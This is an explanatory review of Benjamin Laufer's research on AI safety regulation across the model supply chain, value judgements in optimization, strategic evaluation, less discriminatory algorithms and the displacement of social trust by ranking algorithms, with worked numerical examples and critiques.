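Laufer explained the policy argument in Fast Company Middle East as the European Commission prepared to enforce parts of the EU AI Act. The Act has separate requirements for model makers and for companies that build applications. He asks readers to imagine a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own checks, knowing that every restaurant will do a final inspection. Similarly, a model maker may do less safety work if the company that builds on its model has to meet a safety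 standard. Laufer therefore favours carefully set duties on both. He advises anyone judging a proposed rule to ask whom it targets and how the other companies will respond.

Laufer defines a "weak" rule as a floor at or below the safety level firms would have reached without regulation. The definition is hard to apply because a regulator can't observe that level. A floor of 0.45 backfires in the worked example, but if unregulated safety had been 0.3, the same floor would have raised it. He also writes that the model doesn't measure any existing law, or show whether regulators should use liability, audits, taxes or something else.

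The headline of Gizmodo's report, Yildirim (2026), *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, presents a possibility as a rule, although the article itself says that weak regulations "may" backfire. In the worked example, a floor of 0.3 is weak but harmless. The article's subheading recommends strict rules for everyone in the supply chain, but floors that are too strict leave no product.

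Michael Dickens uses "weak" in a different sense in his June 2026 essay *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, which is about whether light-touch rules reduce the risk that a superintelligent AI kills everyone. He would prefer an international ban on building such a system until someone can prove it safe, but thinks weaker rules may be easier to pass in the meantime. He expects them to help only slightly with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He also argues that weak rules may or may not lead to stronger ones. Laufer's game can't show which, because the regulator acts only once. If a weak floor did make a stronger one more likely, a temporary loss of safety might be worth accepting.

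### How well does the model fit real markets?

AI regulation has produced little evidence yet, so Laufer and colleagues turn to other industries. In the 1990s, a US court held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post because it moderated content, while another court had cleared CompuServe, which didn't. Congress then passed Section 230, partly out of concern that such rulings would discourage moderation. The parallel is loose, because the Prodigy ruling penalized a firm for its own safety work and didn't encourage it to rely on someone else's.

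Amazon's delivery contractors are a closer match. After fatal crashes, Amazon denied liability, saying the contractors were responsible, but journalists found that Amazon's policies had pressured the contractors. Some labour regulators favour "joint employment", in which several companies share duties to the same workers, much as the two floors divide duties between the generalist and the specialist. Neither comparison shows that a weak rule made people less safe than no rule would have.

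The model also depends on buyers paying for safety. If they pay nothing for it, unregulated firms invest nothing in it, so no floor can reduce safety, as the PNAS version acknowledges. The effect also shrinks as buyers become less willing to pay. If they paid half as much for safety in the worked example, unregulated safety would be 0.25, and only floors between about 0.19 and 0.25 would backfire. Backfiring is therefore a greater concern for clinical software, where hospitals may pay to avoid errors, than for products whose buyers ignore harm to strangers.

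A more serious problem is that the specialist in the model can fully replace the generalist's safety work, although Laufer acknowledges that real specialists have trouble finding inherited weaknesses. The theorem still holds if the specialist's work is merely expensive, but it may not hold if the specialist can't fix some flaws at all. The rule's effect would then depend on what the regulator can measure. If the regulator could test the whole product accurately, a specialist might refuse a flawed AI model, and the generalist would have to fix it. If the regulator could test only the specialist's own work, the product could pass with the generalist's flaws still in it.

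In the game, the specialist also can't make the model less safe. Laufer and colleagues note in the June revision that fine-tuning a model for performance can weaken its safeguards in practice, especially when its weights are open, but they leave that for later work.

Enforcement in the game is also perfect, and the generalist cuts its investment only because it is sure the specialist will comply. Suppose the floor is 0.4. If the generalist thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that the specialist will ignore the floor without being caught, it does better by investing 0.25 as before. Poor enforcement could prevent the floor from backfiring in this case, but it would also make the firms' promises less reliable when both have floors.

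Competition might also keep a safety rule from backfiring. Laufer and colleagues suggest that if several companies offered general-purpose models, specialists could choose one whose maker had invested enough in safety. A generalist that also sells to unregulated industries would have another reason not to cut back on safety, since no law would make its customers there make up the difference. Firms could also write minimum safety levels into their contracts. In the game, they can agree only on a fixed split of revenue, so some of the benefit of regulation comes from that restriction.

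Finally, like the earlier game, this one leaves out harm to patients and others unless that harm reduces revenue. The model can show that two floors would make both firms richer and the product safer, but not how much safety the public should demand, or when a product is too dangerous to sell.

### Rules about openness

The openness game that Qiu, Laufer and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 also includes a regulator. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its requirements, but it is unclear how open a model must be to qualify. In the game, the regulator chooses a threshold for openness and a penalty for models that fall below it. The generalist then decides how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to fine-tune it.

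Their main result is that the model's initial performance determines whether raising the penalty or the threshold does more to change the generalist's release decision. In an invented example, the generalist receives half of the revenue from a closed model. Making the model open enough to meet the threshold would reduce the generalist's total benefit, including any gain in reputation, to 35% of revenue. If the product earns 4, opening the model costs the generalist 0.6, so a fixed penalty of 1 is enough to make it open the model. If a better product earns 10, opening the model costs 1.5, so the generalist would rather pay the penalty.

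## Who sets the goals and measures of an algorithmic system, and who checks them?

In Laufer's games, everyone agrees on what counts as performance and safety, and a single number represents each. In practice, somebody has to choose what a system should aim for and how to measure it. Several of Laufer's other papers are about who makes those choices and how outsiders can check them.

### Value judgements in an optimization

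An optimization problem has three parts. The decision variable is whatever the decision-maker can change, the objective is the quantity to maximize or minimize, and the constraints rule some options out. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum argue that people make value judgements when they specify each part, and that those judgements are easy to overlook because the result looks neutral.

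Treating a value as the objective rather than a constraint can change the outcome considerably, as an invented example shows. A developer plans a tower of 100 flats. A flat at market rent brings in 10 a year, a rent-stabilized flat brings in 4, and the city requires at least 20 rent-stabilized flats. To maximize income, the developer will build exactly 20 and take in 880. If a public agency builds the same tower and wants as many rent-stabilized flats as possible, but needs an income of at least 640 to cover its costs, it will build 60. Both consider income and affordability, but the developer treats affordability as a constraint, while the agency treats it as the objective. Laufer and colleagues make the same comparison for city transport, between a private contractor that has to provide some service to poor neighbourhoods and a public agency that tries to maximize access within its budget.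 Making a value the objective isn't always right, because a car designed only to be as safe as possible would never be driven.

They identify six problems that people may neglect when they use optimization:

- The model omits a value or puts it in the wrong place. A shirt company that minimizes only the cost of cloth may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions.
- The modeller separates decisions that affect each other. A transport authority might choose its carpool lanes first and its tolls later, although both change how many people drive. Repeated decisions can also reinforce themselves, as when predictive policing software keeps sending officers to places where police have recorded crime before.
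- The objective reflects only some people's interests. A company board without union members may prefer dividends to higher pay.
- The measurements are imprecise or biased.
- Someone simplifies the problem so that a computer can solve it, then calls the answer optimal without explaining how far from the true optimum it might be.
- People assume that an optimal decision is an ethical one. With a suitable objective and constraints, any decision can be optimal.

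A biased measurement skewed a health-care algorithm that helped distribute services among 200 million Americans a year. Its designers wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but they trained it to predict which patients would cost the most. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs. The algorithm therefore recommended extra resources for fewer of them, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

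Most of these problems also arise without optimization. A manager who picks a factory by instinct can ignore its working conditions too, and a written objective at least gives outsiders something to inspect. The researchers who studied the health-care algorithm could trace the source of its bias because they could see the objective. The paper's main weakness is that it offers no way to tell a legitimate objective from an illegitimate one, which Laufer and colleagues leave as an open question. They also exclude game-theoretic models from their criticism, because such models describe behaviour and don't justify decisions. That exemption is hard to apply to Laufer's safety game, because he later used it to advise regulators.

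### When gaming a test is the evaluator's fault

People often change their behaviour to pass a test, and computer scientists usually model this as a contest between the person and the evaluator. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) adds society as a third party, because evaluators can also act in their own interests in ways that harm everyone else.

They describe a person's situation as a "state", which includes her abilities and how she acquired them. They then define four sets of states:

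- I_s contains the states that society wants the test to identify.
- I_e contains the states that the evaluator wants to identify.
- P contains the states that pass the test.
- R contains the states that the person can reach with the effort she has available.

She can pass if at least one state is in both R and P. Each state is either inside or outside each set, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. In a good test, the people who pass are the ones society wants to pass, so P matches I_s.

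The main example is an imaginary law firm that takes applicants to play golf because it prefers people from wealthy families. Some real law schools offer golf lessons, often aimed at women, to students who never learned to play. The table shows five of the possible outcomes and leaves out R.

| Candidate | Does society want her to pass? | Does the firm want her? | Does she pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
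| Strong record, grew up playing golf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong record, learned golf at law school | Yes | No | Yes |
| Strong record, had few chances to network | Yes | No | No |
| Weak record, networked over golf | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weak record, lied about her experience | No | No | Yes |

The candidate who took lessons and the one who lied both got past a firm that didn't want them. The lessons corrected a mistake in the test, while the lie caused a new one. If we looked only at the firm and the candidates, we might miss this difference and accuse both candidates of gaming the test. Laufer and colleagues conclude that we can't judge a candidate's strategy without also judging what the evaluator is trying to do.

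This defence of gaming has a limit. Suppose 50 strong candidates and 50 weak ones apply, 20 in each group play golf, and the firm hires only golfers. It makes 50 mistakes, because it rejects 30 strong candidates and hires 20 weak ones. If 15 more of the strong candidates learn golf, it makes only 35 mistakes. But if 15 more of the weak ones also learn, it makes 50 again. The lessons have then given people from poorer families a better chance, without helping the firm find good lawyers.

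Sometimes the evaluator and the person being evaluated want the same outcome, and it harms society. In a study of 200 US colleges, the share of letter grades that were As rose from 15% in 1960 to 43% in 2009. High grades help students find jobs, and satisfied graduates may donate to their college, so neither side has much reason to object. But it then becomes harder to tell from grades who did well.

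"Society" is the least precise part of the model. Laufer and colleagues use the word both for regulators and for public values in general, and they acknowledge that it combines many values. In college admissions, people disagree about what the test should find, so there is no settled I_s to compare with the results. Colleges can exploit that disagreement by using vague terms such as "holistic review". An evaluator that wanted a biased result can also blame it on the difficulty of measurement.

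### What counts as a less discriminatory algorithm?

Discrimination law gives people one way to challenge an evaluator's test. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a firm can be liable for a policy that disadvantages a protected group even if it did not intend to discriminate. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) describe how such a case works in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* A rejected loan applicant first shows that the lender approves one group less often than another. The lender can reply that its policy serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The applicant can still win by presenting an alternative policy that would meet this need equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

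The standard for "equally well" is unsettled. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts have required an "equally effective" alternative, while the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has suggested the looser standard of "comparably effective".

A court can't compare the two models just by measuring their accuracy and the gap each produces. Laufer and colleagues show this with a deliberately absurd rule that approves exactly those people in the lender's original data who repaid their loans, and everyone who applied later. The rule is perfectly accurate on the original data and produces no gap on the later data, yet no lender could use it. A court would reject this rule at once, but flexible models can memorize data in ways that are harder to spot. Developers normally check for this with data they have held back, but by the time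 of a trial there is none left.

Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance on new data. A court must be able to reasonably project that the alternative will be at least as accurate as the firm's model and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. An alternative much more complex than the firm's model would be one warning sign. The definition leaves a lot to the court's judgement, and the paper gives only general guidance on how to make the projection. The paper also leaves open whether courts should use data from after the firm started using its model. Such data may show which of two apparently equal models is fairer, but the firm could not have known this when it chose between them.

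A firm might object that reducing the gap always makes a model less accurate. To test this, Laufer and colleagues define a model's utility as the fraction of good applicants it approves minus λ times the fraction of bad applicants it approves, where λ is the relative cost of approving bad ones. Suppose λ is 1 and two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group 1, 60 would repay, and in group 2, 40 would. A lender that predicted perfectly would have a utility of 1 and a gap of 20 percentage points. It could close the gap by rejecting 20 good applicants from group 1. It would then approve 80 of the 100 good applicants and none of the bad ones, for a utility of 0.8. The general formula is

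U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋]·(BR₁ − BR₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the fractions of each group who would repay. For any model with a utility of U* or less, there is an alternative with no gap and at least the same utility. A lender that approved 80% of good applicants and 30% of bad ones would have a utility of only 0.5, so it couldn't argue that its gap was mathematically unavoidable. However, this calculation relies on knowing who will repay. It proves that a better rule exists, but not that a real lender could find it.

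Another objection is that the search for a less discriminatory alternative is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known fast method works in every case. But they show that a firm with full information about the population could quickly get as close to the best alternative as it liked. Such an approximation would be enough if courts ignored very small improvements.

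They then tried a simple search on two public datasets, one for predicting who earns over $50,000 and one for predicting creditworthiness in Germany. They trained 10,000 versions of each model, changing only the random seed or the sample of training data. In each trial they drew up to 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another.

On the income data, resampling reduced the gap by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and 1 point for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also gained a little utility. On the much smaller German dataset, no reduction was statistically significant. Even on the income data, the resampled random forest that Laufer and colleagues picked was the fairest candidate only 37% of the time. A firm that searches honestly will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be fairer,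 so they warn against punishing firms for such rejections.

Others have since worked on the problem of limited data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The paper's definition requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group.

Laufer's definition takes the training data and the prediction target as given, which is its biggest limitation. If every candidate model predicted health costs, for example, a search among them might never correct the bias in the health-care algorithm. Applicants can challenge the data or the target in court, but they need a separate argument.

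### How much searching is enough?

Retraining a model once more might always produce a fairer one, so a firm needs to know when it can stop. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose that it can stop once the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is at most c/b, where the firm specifies both c, the cost of training another model, and b, the value of reducing the gap by one unit.

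The firm doesn't know this expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit. The reduction equals the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The improvement can't be larger than the current gap. After t models, the firm can be 95% confident that the chance is no more than

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)).

This limit holds for every t at once, so the firm can check its results as it goes and stop whenever they are good enough.

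Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points. After 100 models, the chance of beating it is at most about 7%, so one more model would reduce the gap by at most 0.7 points on average. After 1,000 models, the limit is about 0.1 points. If training a model costs $10 and the firm values a one-point reduction at $100, it can stop at 1,000 models. If it values that reduction at $1,000, it may have to train over 12,000.

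The firm can show this calculation to a court as evidence of a sufficient search. But the firm also chooses b, and a low value makes a short search look sufficient. Hays and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer from when a firm stopped searching how much it valued a smaller gap. They don't say what that value should be, and official guidance has varied. In 2020, the US housing department stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative. In 2023, it said that some added cost would not rule an alternative out.

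In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the gap often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. The rule generally continued for tens of models longer than necessary, and even longer on the mortgage data.

Training each of these models on a sample of 3,000 people cost about $0.00004. Real lenders may have millions of records. Training would then cost more and the retrained models would probably be more alike, so retraining might help lenders less. The guarantee also covers only the training procedure that the firm chose. A different dataset or set of inputs might reduce the gap much further.

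### What ranking algorithms replace

People use social media ranking algorithms for purposes their owners didn't design them to serve. In *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Laufer and Nissenbaum argue that these algorithms displace older social processes. They define a process as a set of rules, conventions and institutions that serves some purpose. Elections, drug trials and peer review are examples. A process is sound if it achieves its purpose.

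They imagine someone who believes that Donald Trump won the 2020 US election because many posts in her Twitter feed say so. Elections have detailed rules for who can vote, how officials count the votes and who announces the result. If the rules produce an unfair result, people can point to the failure and demand changes. Twitter's algorithm chose posts that would hold users' attention for advertisers, so it had no particular tendency to favour true claims. An algorithm can suit one purpose and not another. Reddit's voting system is a reasonable way to find popular jokes, but not to assess the risks of a vaccine.

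News reporting shows why removing bad content doesn't solve the problem. A good news report names its author and sources, so readers can check the claims and know who is responsible for them. The Associated Press has extra requirements for anonymous sources, including a manager's approval. Twitter apparently penalized posts that linked to other sites, which encouraged people to share screenshots of headlines and charts with no link to the source. If moderators delete a false screenshot, readers still can't check the others. The algorithm also keeps rewarding the same kinds of posts, so new ones replace those that moderators remove. Moderation is also error-prone. A 2020 report from New York University estimated that Facebook flagged over 3 million posts a day and made about 300,000 mistakes.

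The essay is less convincing about how much has been lost. Laufer and Nissenbaum don't measure how far social media has replaced older processes, or whether its users would otherwise have read well-sourced news. They cite a 2020 study in which personalizing YouTube's results by watch history led to more misinformation. This is evidence of bad recommendations, but it doesn't show that YouTube replaced older processes. Laufer and Nissenbaum also compare journalism at its best with platforms as they actually work, although they acknowledge that traditional media gave a privileged few too much control.

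In a postscript, Laufer and Nissenbaum extend the argument to chatbots. They warn that correcting chatbots' errors won't be enough if people neglect the independent sources they would need to spot those errors.

### What researchers choose to study

Researchers who check algorithms must also decide what to measure. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, examined these decisions at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the main conference in the field. They classified 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 by hand and used software to find common topics and groups of papers that cite each other. They also emailed a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organizers, and 60 replied.

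Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, compared with 26% each for accountability and transparency (a paper could have several topics). Most fairness papers were about differences in outcomes between groups, and few were about whether the procedure itself was fair. Papers on accountability mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards and included little about regulation or enforcement, which Laufer later studied in his safety game.

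The field also relied heavily on a few datasets. Of the 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 19% used Adult (the income data described above), 17% used COMPAS (criminal risk scores), and 11% used German Credit. Only 23 of all the papers used original real-world data. Two years later, Laufer's own experiments on less discriminatory algorithms used Adult and German Credit.

Respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how its mix of disciplines affected peer review. They generally thought its research had achieved less in the real world than it should have, and some worried about its ties to industry. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian".

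Only 6.5% of the people contacted replied, so these opinions may not be typical. Laufer and colleagues also disclose that they all hold liberal or left-wing views and that their experiences of the conference shaped their questions. The paper counts are more reliable, but they end in 2021, when work on law, ethics and accountability was already becoming more common.
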